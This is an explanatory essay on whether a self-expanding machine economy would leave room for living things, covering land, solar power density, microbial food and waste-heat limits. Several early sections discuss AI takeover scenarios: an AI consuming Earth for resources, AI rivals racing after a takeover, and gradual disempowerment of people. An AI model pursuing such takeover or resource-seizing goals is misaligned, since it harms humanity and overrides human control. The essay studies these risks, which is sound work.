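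Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* (2025), part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They doubt that an AI would pick up such preferences at all, and they think any it did pick up would interact with all its others. In their example, people who love nature might still remove malaria mosquitoes, or give anaesthetic to animals that parasites are eating alive, if they had the power. An AI slightly fond of people might similarly keep an edited version of them. It might also decide that all animals count nearly equally and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals.

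The conservation example suggests that even someone powerful who cares about nature might alter the biosphere, but it does not show that they would destroy it. Someone who removes mosquitoes from a forest still leaves it the sunlight and plant growth that a machine economy threatens. The reply is therefore a stronger objection to the hope for a good human future than to the hope that living things will keep some energy.

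Even a tiny fraction of an AI's resources could be a large amount. If an AI could reach several billion galaxies, a billionth of its resources would be several galaxies, each with roughly a hundred billion stars. An AI that valued every extra star as much as the last would give up those galaxies only if it valued a living Earth more than all their stars. An AI that cared only weakly about life on Earth would still spare Earth if it set aside a small share of its resources for each thing it liked, or if it had little use for more stars once it had billions. Nobody knows which kind of AI developers would build, and Christiano and Greenblatt's argument depends heavily on the answer.

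How much machines would give up by sparing Earth depends on when they make the choice. Earth's share of sunlight is 4.5 parts in ten billion only for an economy that already surrounds the Sun. While industry is confined to Earth, sparing fertile land means giving up a large part of all the land there is. Humans have always been in that position. They spend over $100 billion a year on conservation, which is about a thousandth of world output and far more than Christiano's trillionth, yet they still appropriate between a fifth and a third of potential plant growth on land because they needed the land for food and had nowhere else to farm.

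An AI loses much more by waiting if it has rivals. If all AIs waited a month, together they may lose less than a billionth of what they will ever have. But in an economy that doubles every year, an AI that waits a month while its rival does not will stay about 6 per cent smaller than the rival, and one that waits a year will be half its size. Christiano considers conflict between powerful AI systems the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover, and Greenblatt lists an industrial race without coordination among the cases in which slight care would not be enough. In such a race, an AI that cared about the biosphere could still help to destroy it to avoid falling behind.

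Yudkowsky and Soares regard all these possibilities as distractions from the main danger. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* (2025), they argue that an AI would most likely consume Earth for resources. They base this on the premise that developers cannot yet make an AI care about anything in particular. The sunlight calculation neither strengthens nor weakens their argument.

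### Whether trade or caution would protect Earth

An AI that cared about nothing on Earth might still spare the planet in exchange for something. This hope is usually based on comparative advantage, the economist David Ricardo's finding that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. In Yudkowsky's example, two countries each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Working alone, the more productive country needs 26 hours and the other needs 50. If the more productive country makes all 60 buns and trades 30 of them for 15 hot dogs, it needs 25 hours and the other needs 45.

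The calculation assumes that both countries continue to exist and keep their land. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* (2024) points out that a party that can take another's resources does not have to trade for them. Horses could still pull carts after people had cars, but their work was no longer worth the cost of their feed. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in the 1910s and about 3 million by 1960. Trade would give an AI a reason to leave sunlight to people only if they could use it to produce more of what the AI wanted than the AI could produce itself.

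Even if people traded successfully with machines, this would do little for other species. People might sell their labour or knowledge, but they could do that from a shelter. A rainforest's most obvious product for a machine civilisation is information, such as the genes and proteins of its species, and an AI could copy that once and keep it.

An AI might also show restraint out of caution. It might suspect that it was in a simulation testing how it treated its makers, or expect to meet aliens who would judge it by its record or pay for surviving humans. Greenblatt counts possibilities like these among the reasons an AI might keep people alive. Soares agrees that an AI might save people's brain-states and sell them to aliens, but considers this a poor substitute for survival. An archive would probably satisfy most such buyers and take far fewer resources to maintain than a living planet. Caution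 would protect ecosystems only if the AI expected its judges to object to their loss.

### What machines could bid for a hectare

A market could also produce a similar result, with no superintelligence in charge. Anton Korinek and the economist Joseph Stiglitz examined this possibility in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (2017). If machines can replace workers and also need a scarce resource, such as land or energy, adding machines raises the price of that resource and lowers wages. In the extreme case, people can't earn enough to buy what they need to live. Korinek and Stiglitz compare this to the trap described by Thomas Malthus, in which population grows until food runs short, except that here the growing population is machines.

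A textbook formula illustrates the mechanism. In it, output is L^0.7 × T^0.3, where T is a fixed amount of land and L is all labour, human and machine, assuming a machine can perfectly replace a worker. Each worker earns the value of what one more worker would add, and each unit of land earns the value of what one more unit would add. If L rises tenfold, wages fall by half and rents rise fivefold, so an hour's wage pays for only a tenth as much land. Technical progress could raise both wages and rents, but it would not change the ratio between them.

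A hectare of land can bring in far more money from solar power than from grain. If solar panels of 20 per cent efficiency covered it completely, they would deliver about 400 kilowatts on average. That is 3,500 megawatt-hours a year, worth about $70,000 at $20 per megawatt-hour. Real solar parks produce less per hectare because they leave gaps between panels. The world's average grain yield is roughly 4 tonnes per hectare, worth $800 at $200 a tonne. A very productive maize field in the American Midwest might bring in $2,000 per hectare.

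These are revenues, and a landowner can collect only what is left after other costs. At recent prices, installing the 2 megawatts of panels on the hectare would cost about $1.4 million. Paying that off over 30 years at 5 per cent interest takes about $90,000 a year, so at $20 per megawatt-hour the project would lose money and could pay no rent. Solar developers can afford to rent farmland today because they usually sell electricity at higher prices. In the United States, they often offer several times what a farmer would pay. If automated factories made panels ten times cheaper, the yearly cost would fall to $9,000, and a developer could in principle offer the landowner up to $61,000.

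### Whether cheap power and spare land would hold rents down

That last figure holds only if electricity still sells for $20 per megawatt-hour when panels are ten times cheaper, which is unlikely because competing producers would build more solar parks until the price fell close to their costs. The price would have to fall nearly 90-fold, to about 23 cents, before the hectare's revenue dropped to the $800 that average grain brings in. But rent depends on the gap between price and cost, and competition could close that gap while the price was still well above 23 cents.

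Land is also far from scarce at present. Solar panels on less than half a per cent of it would supply all the energy humanity uses, and much of that area could be desert. Ricardo's theory of rent, which is separate from his theory of trade, implies that while good desert sites remain unused, a developer will pay no more for farmland than the amount saved by building there instead of in the desert.

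That saving could still be enough to displace crops. Suppose generating power on a hectare of farmland close to customers saves $5 per megawatt-hour in transmission costs. That comes to $17,500 a year, more than 20 times the revenue from an average grain crop. Even 50 cents per megawatt-hour would bring in about twice the grain revenue. Spare desert therefore protects distant farmland much better than farmland near cities and ports. It protects more if the customers are machines, because factories and data centres, unlike most people, can move to the desert.

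The objection also weakens as the economy grows. At the same 40 watts per square metre, twenty million square kilometres of desert would supply about 800 TW, which is between five and six doublings of today's energy use. After that, an economy confined to land would have to build outside the deserts, and all the remaining land except Antarctica would allow fewer than three further doublings. Abundant desert is a good reason to expect low rents early on, but not if the economy keeps doubling on Earth. Heat might limit that growth, or the economy might move into space, before the deserts were full.

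Farmers may clear wild land, even before the rent on it rises, to grow the crops that solar panels displace elsewhere. Demand for power near a city could therefore destroy a forest too far from customers for any solar developer to rent.

### Who would bid for a forest

Ecosystems can't own or buy the land they occupy. They survive there because the land isn't worth using, or because people pay, vote or legislate to protect it. How well people can protect it depends on their having income and influence of their own, and both could shrink if machines did all the work.

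Economists disagree about how much income people would have. According to Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage*, people would keep a comparative advantage in tasks that need judgement, because the computing power for those tasks could earn more elsewhere. It also concedes that comparative advantage does not determine how two parties divide the gains. *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless* argues that people are unlikely to be displaced as horses were, since they will own the AIs and spend much of the proceeds on things that other people make. When a reader objected that guaranteed work does not guarantee enough to eat, the author agreed, and replied that the case for high wages rests on history and plausible assumptions, not mathematical proof.

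Unlike horses, people can own land, and those who do gain when machines bid up its rent, even if their wages vanish. Korinek and Stiglitz also point out that governments could tax the owners of scarce resources and compensate everyone else. People as a group could therefore become very rich. But they might not spend the money on forests, because every hectare they kept wild would cost them the rent that machines were offering for it. At $17,500 a hectare per year, the owners of a nature reserve of 10,000 square kilometres would forgo $17.5 billion a year.

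Owners also need institutions that enforce their claims. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose control of these institutions through many small, reasonable decisions, without any AI seizing power. Firms serve people partly because they need workers and customers, and states do so partly because they need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems take over these roles, institutions can prosper while neglecting people, and competition rewards those that neglect them. The losses also reinforce each other. Companies that earn most of their money from machines can use it to influence law and public opinion, and people with less political power then find it harder to defend their incomes.

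Countries that live on oil revenue are a partial precedent. Their governments depend less on taxing citizens, and many give citizens little say. But Norway is rich in oil and democratic, probably because its institutions were strong before the oil arrived. This suggests that the outcome Kulveit and colleagues fear is not inevitable and depends a good deal on the laws a country has before machines produce most of its wealth.

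Ecosystems are more exposed to this process than people are, because they depend entirely on the people who care about them. Citizens who lose their jobs can still vote, own property and complain. A wetland could lose its protection while the citizens who care about it were still comfortable. For example, a government under pressure from fast-growing industries might keep paying pensions, which millions of voters would miss, but quietly relax the rules on building in wetlands.

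### Machines that need different surroundings

Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen, who write about the limits of controlling AI, make a more radical argument, which they call substrate-needs convergence. "Substrate" means the material a system is made of. They consider machinery that maintains and reproduces itself without people. Its parts would vary over time through design changes, faults and interactions with their surroundings. Variants that happened to change their surroundings in ways that helped them last or multiply would become more common. Since electronics and factories work best in different conditions from those cells need, the system would gradually make Earth less fit for life, whatever goals its designers had given it.

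Machines and living things need different conditions in some respects. Water and oxygen corrode metal and damage circuits, but plants and animals can't live without them. Making chips requires extreme temperatures and chemicals that are poisonous to most organisms. People have already altered large areas to suit their equipment by building roads, draining land and clearing corridors under power lines, though they didn't do this to harm wildlife.

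The claim that nobody could stop the drift is much harder to accept. Living things evolve because copying errors slip through and natural selection acts on them. Digital systems can check each copy against the original and correct nearly every error, so designers could make unplanned variation very rare. Landry and Ellen answer that checking code isn't enough, because selection also acts on machines' physical effects, which are too numerous for any controller to predict and correct in full. This is a fair point about perfect control, but a controller doesn't need to predict every effect to notice that oxygen is falling or forests are dying. It could then intervene, if it still wanted to and its rivals allowed it.

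Landry and Ellen's reasoning alone also doesn't establish how fast the drift would happen. It would be an emergency if it took a decade, but of little concern to anyone now alive if it took a million years. Fast industrial growth would shorten the time available for correction.

Machines and living things may compete less because their needs differ. Two species compete most when they need the same things, and machines don't need soil, rain or mild weather. If dry, barren places suit machines better and offer as much sunlight, building there may be cheaper than building where most living things are.

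## The case that machines could leave room for life

Machines run on electricity rather than food, so a growing machine economy does not have to take plant growth away from other species. A solar panel gets far more useful energy from a square metre of ground than a crop does, and people could use some of that energy to make food on much less land than farms use now. If this is right, a machine economy several times the size of today's industry could leave other species with more land than they have now. The argument works well for an economy of fixed size but less well for one that keeps doubling.

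### Land per terawatt

The land an energy supply needs depends on its power density, the average power it delivers per square metre of ground it occupies. Binder has calculated this for a hypothetical solar panel designed for very fast manufacture: a plastic film that robots would unroll across the ground and staple down. At a sunny site, sunlight averages about 200 watts per square metre over day and night. The film would convert 25 per cent of this under test conditions, and losses from dust, heat and wiring would leave 80 per cent of the result:

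200 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 40 watts per square metre

At that density, one terawatt (TW) would need 25,000 square kilometres of film, about the area of Sicily. The 19 TW people now use would need 475,000 square kilometres, about 0.3 per cent of the land. Covering all 147 million square kilometres of land would yield about 6,000 TW, roughly 300 times current use. That total is optimistic, because much of the land is cloudy or far from the equator and gets less than 200 watts per square metre.

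Nobody mass-produces this film. It relies on perovskites, crystals that absorb light so strongly that a layer half a thousandth of a millimetre thick is enough. Laboratory cells of this type have reached 28 per cent efficiency. Moisture and sunlight tend to break them down, but Binder's design requires them to last only a year.

Today's solar parks deliver much less. Nøland, Auxepaules and colleagues (2022), in *Spatial energy density of large-scale electricity generation from power sources worldwide*, compared the electricity produced by 870 power plants with the area of ground they occupied, measured mostly from satellite images. Solar parks averaged 9.9 watts per square metre, a quarter of the film's output. Much of the difference comes from empty ground between the rows of panels. According to Bolinger and Bolinger (2022), in *Land Requirements for Utility-Scale PV*, panels that turn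 to follow the Sun typically cover only 25 to 40 per cent of an array's ground, because closer rows would shade each other.

In *Land-use intensity of electricity production and tomorrow's energy landscape*, Lovering, Swain and colleagues (2022) report a lower figure for solar parks, a median of 5.7 watts per square metre, or 2,000 hectares for each terawatt-hour a year. But about two-thirds of their solar data came from a 2013 survey of early American parks, which Bolinger and Bolinger criticise as out of date. Bolinger and Bolinger mapped 736 parks and found that electricity per hectare rose by 25 to 33 per cent between 2011 and 2019 as panels improved. However, they measured only the arrays, which filled just 69 per cent of the leased site at one Nevada park.

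Global data also fit a figure of about 10 watts per square metre for solar plants. The *Global 10m Resolution PV Power Plant Dataset (2019-2025)*, from the Shenzhen research institute SIAT, puts the area of large solar plants at 16,289 square kilometres in 2025, nearly double the 2019 figure. If these plants generated a little over half of the world's solar electricity, they delivered about 11 watts per square metre.

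| Power source | Watts per square metre | Square kilometres per TW | Share of land for 19 TW | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thin solar film | 40 | 25,000 | 0.3% | Binder's design |
| Today's solar parks | 9.9 | 101,000 | 1.3% | Nøland and colleagues |
| Onshore wind, whole site | 2.1 | 470,000 | 6% | Nøland and colleagues |
| Nuclear, with its mines | 760 | 1,300 | 0.02% | Lovering and colleagues |
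| Biomass | 0.13 | 7.7 million | about 100% | Nøland and colleagues |

The wind figure overstates how much land wind farms occupy, because it counts all the ground between the turbines. Lovering and colleagues found that turbine bases and access roads take only about 1 per cent of a typical site, and farmers can use the rest.

Nuclear power takes very little land. Some of Lovering's co-authors worked at the Breakthrough Institute, a Californian research group that favours nuclear power, but Nøland and colleagues got almost the same result. Counting the exclusion zones around Chernobyl and Fukushima would add about a quarter to the area. Fuel is a bigger problem than land. Reactors now supply about 0.3 TW of electricity and use roughly 65,000 tonnes of uranium a year. At that rate, generating 19 TW would use up the roughly 8 million tonnes in known deposits in about two years. A nuclear machine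 economy would therefore need reactors that breed new fuel, or uranium from seawater or much poorer ores. Poorer ores would require far larger mines than the table assumes.

Land looks plentiful at the scale governments now plan for. According to McGill University's *Making solar power's land use more efficient*, Sarah Marie Jordaan and colleagues studied nearly 69,000 solar installations in 65 countries and concluded that reaching net-zero emissions with rapid growth in solar power would need a negligible share of the world's land, although projects could do substantial local harm. Their conclusion applies to an energy system not many times larger than today's, and a machine economy could outgrow such a system in a few doublings.

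### Solar panels and photosynthesis

Ordinary commercial solar panels convert 20 per cent or more of the sunlight that reaches them, while plants on land convert an average of about 0.6 per cent. A fair comparison has to include the gaps between panels, since the plant average includes bare ground. Leger, Matassa and colleagues (2021), in *Photovoltaic-driven microbial protein production can use land and sunlight more efficiently*, included these gaps for 628 solar parks and found that the median park turned 4.9 per cent of the sunlight on its site into electricity. That is about eight times the plant average, and electricity can do far more work than the same amount of energy in leaves and wood.

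American farmers grow maize for car fuel on about 12 million hectares. In *Ecologically informed solar enables a sustainable energy transition in US croplands*, Sturchio, Gallaher and Grodsky (2025) calculated that a hectare of solar panels yields as much energy as 31 hectares of maize grown for ethanol. Solar's advantage is greater for transport, because an electric motor turns much more of its energy into motion than a petrol engine does.

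American ethanol takes up about 12 million hectares, about seven times as much land as all the large solar plants in the SIAT survey. Solar parks on about 391,000 hectares, 3 per cent of that land, could match the energy in all the ethanol. Solar parks on all of it could generate about 11,700 terawatt-hours a year, more than a third of the world's electricity.

### Food from electricity

People appropriate plant growth mainly to produce food, so machines could help other species most by replacing farms. Leger and colleagues modelled a way to do this with bacteria that get their energy from hydrogen instead of sunlight. In the simplest version, a solar park powers equipment that splits water into hydrogen and oxygen. The bacteria grow in a tank, building their cells from carbon dioxide captured from the air, and a processing plant then extracts the protein.

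Energy is lost at each step. The park captures 4.9 per cent of the sunlight, the hydrogen holds 70 per cent of the electricity spent on making it, and the bacteria keep 32 per cent of the energy in the hydrogen. About 55 per cent of the energy in the cells is in usable protein. Only about two-thirds of the electricity goes into making hydrogen, because the plant also has to capture carbon dioxide, supply nutrients, stir and cool the tanks, and process the cells. The overall efficiency is therefore:

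0.049 × 0.70 × 0.32 × 0.55 × 0.67 = 0.004, or 0.4 per cent

This is slightly lower than the average efficiency of plants on land. The bacteria still produce more food than crops because so much of their output is edible. A soybean plant puts most of its growth into stems, leaves and roots, and its field is bare for part of the year. Leger and colleagues calculated that a sunny hectare could yield 15 tonnes of bacterial protein a year, enough for more than 500 people. Soybeans, the staple crop with the highest protein yield, produce about 1.1 tonnes of protein per hectare, enough for 40 people.

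The advantage in calories is smaller. If farm animals eat the whole cells, the calorie yield at sunny sites is two to four times that of the best crops. People cannot eat whole bacterial cells in large amounts, because the nucleic acids in them can cause gout. The estimates leave out the energy needed to build the production facilities, and the growth efficiencies come from laboratory experiments. Even so, the protein yield could fall by half and still be several times that of soybeans.

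Companies have started to build such plants, but on a tiny scale. In 2024 the Finnish company Solar Foods opened a factory near Helsinki that feeds hydrogen and carbon dioxide to bacteria to make a protein-rich powder. Its planned output of about 160 tonnes a year would provide enough protein for fewer than 4,000 people, which is less than a millionth of the protein in the world's soybean crop. The factory shows that the bacteria can produce food outside a laboratory, but not that the food can compete with crops on price.

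Leger and colleagues estimated that microbial protein would cost $4 to $5 per kilogram. This was close to the price of pea protein, but protein in soybean meal cost only about $1. Their figures imply that each kilogram takes nearly 60 kilowatt-hours of electricity. At $20 per megawatt-hour, the electricity alone would cost more than the soybean protein. Microbial food could therefore replace most animal feed only if power and equipment became much cheaper, which a self-expanding machine economy might achieve.

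### How much farmland microbes could release

The average person eats roughly 35 grams of animal protein a day, including fish, or about 105 million tonnes a year worldwide. Solar parks covering 70,000 square kilometres could power the production of as much microbial protein, at a yield of 15 tonnes per hectare a year. Production would use about 0.7 TW, a fifth of the world's present electricity.

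Livestock now use about 32 million square kilometres of pasture and roughly a third of all cropland, another 5 million square kilometres. Replacing them completely could release up to 37 million square kilometres, more than a quarter of the land outside Antarctica. It would also free the roughly 4.5 TW of plant growth that livestock take as feed and grazing.

These figures give an upper limit. Many people would not give up meat and milk for bacterial protein, and herders in dry regions often have no other way to make a living from their land. *Microbial Proteins* (2025), a review, estimates a smaller saving, with microbial protein needing 10 to 100 times less land than livestock farming. Even a tenfold saving would free nine-tenths of the 37 million square kilometres if microbial protein replaced livestock farming completely.

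A partial change is more likely, and the amount of land it freed would depend on who ate the protein. If farmers fed the protein to pigs and chickens in place of soybeans, most of the world's 1.2 million square kilometres of soybean fields could be freed, but hardly any pasture. Cheaper feed might also make meat cheaper and lead people to eat more of it.

### What happened to the land that fed horses

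Machines have already freed land by replacing horses and mules. Around 1915, growing feed for the 26 million horses and mules in the United States took roughly a quarter of the country's harvested cropland, about 37 million hectares. By 1960, tractors, lorries and cars had replaced almost nine-tenths of the animals, and nearly all of that land was available for other uses.

Most of the land that had grown feed for horses stayed in farming. The harvested area changed little between 1920 and 1950, as farmers switched to growing food for people and feed for cattle, pigs and chickens. Soybeans, a minor crop in 1920, covered nearly 10 million hectares by 1960.

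The country's forests had been shrinking for three centuries, but their total area stopped falling around 1920, even though the population grew by about 70 per cent over the next forty years. Farmers could grow some of the extra food on land that had fed horses, so they had less reason to clear forest. Fertiliser and better seed also helped by raising yields, especially after 1940, so tractors were only part of the cause. Other species benefited mostly because farmers cleared less forest, rather than because fields returned to nature.

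Farmers later went back to growing fuel for transport. Maize for ethanol takes up 12 million hectares, about a third of the area that once fed horses and mules. Engines that could run on oil had made this use of land unnecessary, but government policy created new demand for fuel crops.

The same policy shows that freed land may not return to nature even when a government pays for it. The US Conservation Reserve Program pays farmers to replace crops with lasting vegetation, but Sturchio and colleagues report that support for ethanol has sometimes made growing maize more profitable. Solar developers can outbid farmers too, so in a machine economy the owners of an abandoned pasture might lease it for more panels.

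Cheaper energy would encourage growth too. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because people found new uses for the cheaper power. Economists call this a rebound. A machine economy could use cheap power to build more machines. Replacing today's solar parks with the thin film would quadruple the power from each hectare, but an economy that doubled every year would need as much land as before after two years.

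### Plants and animals under solar panels

If machines spread across farmland, their effect on wildlife will depend partly on whether other species can live among the solar panels. *Solar farm management influences breeding bird responses in an arable-dominated landscape* (2025), by a team led by Joshua Copping of the RSPB, Britain's main bird charity, reports bird counts from six solar farms in eastern England and from nearby arable land. According to Discover Wildlife's *Solar farms managed for nature boost bird abundance and diversity*, there were 12 birds per 200-metre stretch on the arable land, 17 on solar farms with simple vegetation, and 35 on those managed partly for wildlife.

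Intensive arable land supports few birds, so it is easy for a solar park to have more. Secker et al. also point out that researchers have mostly counted birds on solar parks and have hardly studied whether the birds nest there. A park could attract birds from nearby to feed without any of them raising young there.

Other comparisons are less favourable. *Insect Community Diversity in Photovoltaic Power Station* (2025) found that plant-eating insects were more numerous and more varied outside a solar station than inside it. Predatory insects were also more numerous outside, but no more varied. In *Systematic review protocol for evaluating the ecological effects of ground-mounted photovoltaic facilities*, Koppensteiner, Piayda and colleagues (2026) still describe the evidence on animals as limited.

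In *A mosaic of microclimates*, Armstrong, Loughran and colleagues (2026) reviewed 33 publications and found that soil shaded by solar panels is generally cooler, moister and more stable in temperature. Results for air temperature were mixed: of 14 studies, six found no significant difference under the panels, five found warming and two found cooling. Nearly a quarter of all the studies took no measurements outside the solar facility, and only one examined how these changes affected where particular species could live.

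Plant growth around solar panels depends on how much light gets past them. *Environmental Heterogeneity Imposed by Photovoltaic Array Alters Grassland Soil Microbial Communities* (2025) describes a grassland site where the ground midway between rows received about 70 per cent of direct sunlight and the ground at the panel edges 42 to 47 per cent of the day's light. In dry places, growth may fall by less than the light does, because shade saves water.

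The film in Binder's design would lie flat without such gaps and block nearly all plant growth on the 25,000 square kilometres it needed for each terawatt. Today's parks need four times as much land for the same power, so they would preserve more plant growth only if their vegetation kept more than three-quarters of its normal growth. That seems possible in dry grassland but unlikely in wet, fertile places, where plants need the light more than the shade. Covering a small area completely and leaving the rest alone would probably be better for wildlife there.

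### Harm to deserts and beyond the fence

Covering deserts with solar panels reduces plant growth only slightly, but many desert species live nowhere else, and a measure based on plant growth barely counts them. Lovering and colleagues note that in California, natural scrubland and shrubland already hold more of the large solar plants than any other type of land. *Practitioner perceptions of biodiversity criteria for solar suitability analyses* (2026) warns that threatened species may need the same cheap, flat, sunny land that developers prefer.

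The effects can also spread beyond the panels. One of the studies that Armstrong and colleagues reviewed found that a solar facility in the Arizona desert was 3 to 4 °C warmer at night than its surroundings. Another study nearby found warmer days but no significant difference at night, though the two teams placed their sensors at different heights. Other researchers detected warmer air more than 300 metres outside a facility, with signs of heat and water stress in plants. A small solar park surrounded by open desert would probably do little damage, but thousands of parks close together could leave few places unaffected.

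Roads, pipes and power lines do much of their damage by breaking up habitat. *Energy Sprawl Is the Largest Driver of Land Use Change* (2016) puts the direct footprint of electricity from shale gas at 0.19 square kilometres per terawatt-hour and its effect on the wider landscape at 5.08, about 27 times as much. Solar parks are more compact than gas fields, but parks in remote deserts would need long power lines to reach cities. Lovering and colleagues' figures exclude power lines and the mines that supply materials for panels and turbines.

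Earlier research put the land for mining and manufacturing at less than 1 per cent of the total for renewable power, so including it would hardly change the areas in the table. Area is a poor measure of a mine's effects, though, because mine waste can poison rivers far downstream. By Binder's estimates, the film, cables and storage for 18 TW would contain about 16 million tonnes of copper. Miners move roughly 200 tonnes of rock for each tonne of copper, so they would have to dig up some 3 billion tonnes. A 1,000 TW system would need nearly all the copper in the world's known reserves.

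The film's short life adds a risk of pollution, which could poison wildlife even if a machine economy left it plenty of land. Enough film for 18 TW would contain about 1.1 million tonnes of lead and would wear out after a year. Even if recyclers recovered 99 per cent of the lead, 11,000 tonnes would escape every year. Longer-lasting panels would reduce the loss but take more energy to make, which would slow the economy's growth.

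### When the land would run out

If the economy kept doubling, even the most efficient use of land would only delay the point at which machines needed fertile ground. The following table assumes that the film delivers 40 watts per square metre everywhere.

| Land covered with film | Million square kilometres | Power (TW) | Doublings from 19 TW |
|---|---|---|---|
| As much as all built land today | 1.3 | 52 | 1.5 |
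| All deserts | 20 | 800 | 5.4 |
| Deserts, pasture and cropland for feed | 57 | 2,300 | 6.9 |
| All land, including Antarctica | 147 | 5,900 | 8.3 |

The case that machines could leave room for life is strong up to about 50 TW. The machines would need no more land than people have already built on, and they could occupy land where little grows. Replacing even a small part of livestock farming would free more land than the machines took.

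The case would fail on land alone at about 800 TW, when solar film would cover every desert. With solar parks like today's, it would fail at about 200 TW, two doublings sooner. Many desert species would be threatened well before then. Ending all livestock farming would release enough land for at most one and a half more doublings, and fewer in practice because some pasture is itself desert. Those doublings would use all the released land, leaving none of it for wildlife.

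Because the economy would keep doubling, its owners could also leave a great deal of room for life if they accepted a somewhat earlier end to growth on land. Setting aside half of the deserts would bring that end forward by just one doubling, or one year for the fastest economy considered here.

Nuclear power could postpone the shortage of land much further. If there were enough fuel, reactors could produce 6,000 TW on only about 5 per cent of the land, but all the energy they released would heat the planet.

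## The case that heat would stop growth on Earth first

Reactors that supplied 6,000 TW of electricity would release about 18,000 TW of heat, equal to 15 per cent of the sunlight Earth absorbs. Some researchers therefore expect heat to end the growth of energy use on Earth before land or fuel runs out. How soon that would happen depends heavily on the power source. Heat that killed forests might not stop machines.

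### How used energy becomes heat, and how Earth sheds it

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. A motor turns electricity into motion, and friction turns the motion into heat. A computer chip turns nearly all its electricity into heat directly. Refined metal and charged batteries hold some energy for a while, and a little light escapes to space, but these are small exceptions.

Curtis and Lugauer (2025) point out in *Waste-Heat and Economic Growth in the Very Long Run* that a typical coal plant releases two units of heat for every unit of electricity it generates. The electricity also becomes heat when somebody uses it, so a terawatt of electricity from such a plant produces three terawatts of heat in total. Today's nuclear plants are about as inefficient.

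Earth can lose this heat only as infrared radiation, because the space around it contains almost nothing that could carry heat away. The Stefan-Boltzmann law gives the power that a perfectly black surface radiates:

F = σT⁴

F is the power in watts per square metre, T is the temperature in kelvins (degrees above absolute zero), and σ is a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. Averaged over the globe, Earth absorbs about 238 watts of sunlight per square metre. A black surface radiating that much would be at 255 kelvins, or −18 °C. Earth's surface averages about 15 °C (288 kelvins) because greenhouse gases and clouds absorb most of the radiation from the ground, and the radiation that reaches space comes largely from colder air several kilometres up.

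Extra heat makes the planet warm up until it radiates that heat away as well. Because radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature, a 1 per cent rise in temperature increases it by about 4 per cent. One extra watt per square metre therefore warms the surface by:

288 ÷ (4 × 238) = 0.3 °C

### The warming from 510 TW

Humanity uses 19 TW of energy today, which is 0.04 watts per square metre when averaged over Earth's 510 million square kilometres of surface. One watt per square metre would be 510 TW, about 27 times as much.

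The figure of 0.3 °C is too low because warming causes changes that warm the planet further. Air holds about 7 per cent more water vapour, a greenhouse gas, for each degree of warming. Melting snow and ice expose darker ground and water, which absorb more sunlight. Warming also changes clouds. In *An overview of physical and biogeochemical feedbacks in the climate system*, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) combines these effects with the extra radiation that a warmer planet gives off.

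Carbon dioxide's warming effect gives an estimate of their combined strength. According to the IPCC, doubling its concentration produces a radiative forcing of 3.93 watts per square metre and, as a best estimate, 3 °C of eventual warming, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C. That is about 0.76 °C for each watt per square metre, two and a half times the simple figure. Waste heat enters near the ground rather than throughout the atmosphere, so its effect could differ somewhat, but no better general conversion is available.

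| New heat (TW) | Watts per square metre | Warming without feedbacks (°C) | Warming with feedbacks (°C) | Doublings from 19 TW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 510 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 4.7 |
| 2,100 | 4.1 | 1.2 | 3.1 | 6.8 |
| 4,000 | 7.8 | 2.4 | 6.0 | 7.7 |
| 12,000 | 24 | 7 | possible runaway | 9.3 |

In a runaway greenhouse, warming puts so much water vapour into the air that the planet can no longer radiate heat as fast as it absorbs it, and eventually the oceans boil away. *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth* (Abbot and Malani, 2025) reports that this would start with 10 per cent more sunlight in some climate models, but would take more than 21 per cent in others. If waste heat acts like sunlight, those figures correspond to about 12,000 and 25,000 TW of waste heat.

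The planetary boundary for radiative forcing is one watt per square metre above the pre-industrial level, according to The Field Company's *Planetary Boundaries Explained*. An economy that released 510 TW of new heat would reach that boundary even if greenhouse gases had returned to their natural levels. Greenhouse gases are still far above those levels. Sakschewski and colleagues estimated the forcing from human activity at 2.97 watts per square metre in 2025, twice the level at which they consider the risk high. Globaia's *A Living Planet* (2026) gives 3.1.

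Waste heat today causes only about one-eightieth as much forcing as the 3.1 watts per square metre behind present climate change. It would become important in an economy many times larger that had stopped burning fossil fuels. Removing enough greenhouse gas from the air to cancel all of the present forcing could offset about 1,600 TW of new heat. But an economy already releasing 1,600 TW would add that much again the next time its energy use doubled.

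### New heat and sunlight that was already arriving

Nuclear fission, fusion and fossil fuels all add heat that would not otherwise have reached the surface this year. Power beamed from space does the same, because it comes from sunlight that would have missed the planet. Wind power adds almost nothing, since friction would have turned the wind's energy into heat anyway. For this reason, *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) describes solar and wind power as thermally safe ways to run computers.

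For solar power this is only partly true. A panel absorbs some light that the ground would have reflected back to space. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, count only this extra light as new heat:

new heat = sunlight × (reflectivity of the ground − reflectivity of the panel)

The calculation includes the electricity, which came from the absorbed light and becomes heat wherever people or machines use it.

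The thin film in Binder's design would receive 200 watts of sunlight per square metre and deliver 40 watts of electricity. The assumed reflectivities here are 10 per cent for the film, 35 per cent for bright desert sand and 12 per cent for forest, though real values vary with the site. With these values, each square metre of film would add 200 × (0.35 − 0.10) = 50 watts of new heat in the desert and 200 × (0.12 − 0.10) = 4 watts in the forest.

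| Source of electricity | New heat per TW of electricity (TW) | Electricity at 510 TW of new heat (TW) |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear or fusion plant, one-third efficient | 3 | 170 |
| Dark film on bright desert | 1.25 | 410 |
| Power beamed from space | slightly more than 1 | slightly less than 510 |
| Dark film on forest | 0.1 | land runs out first |

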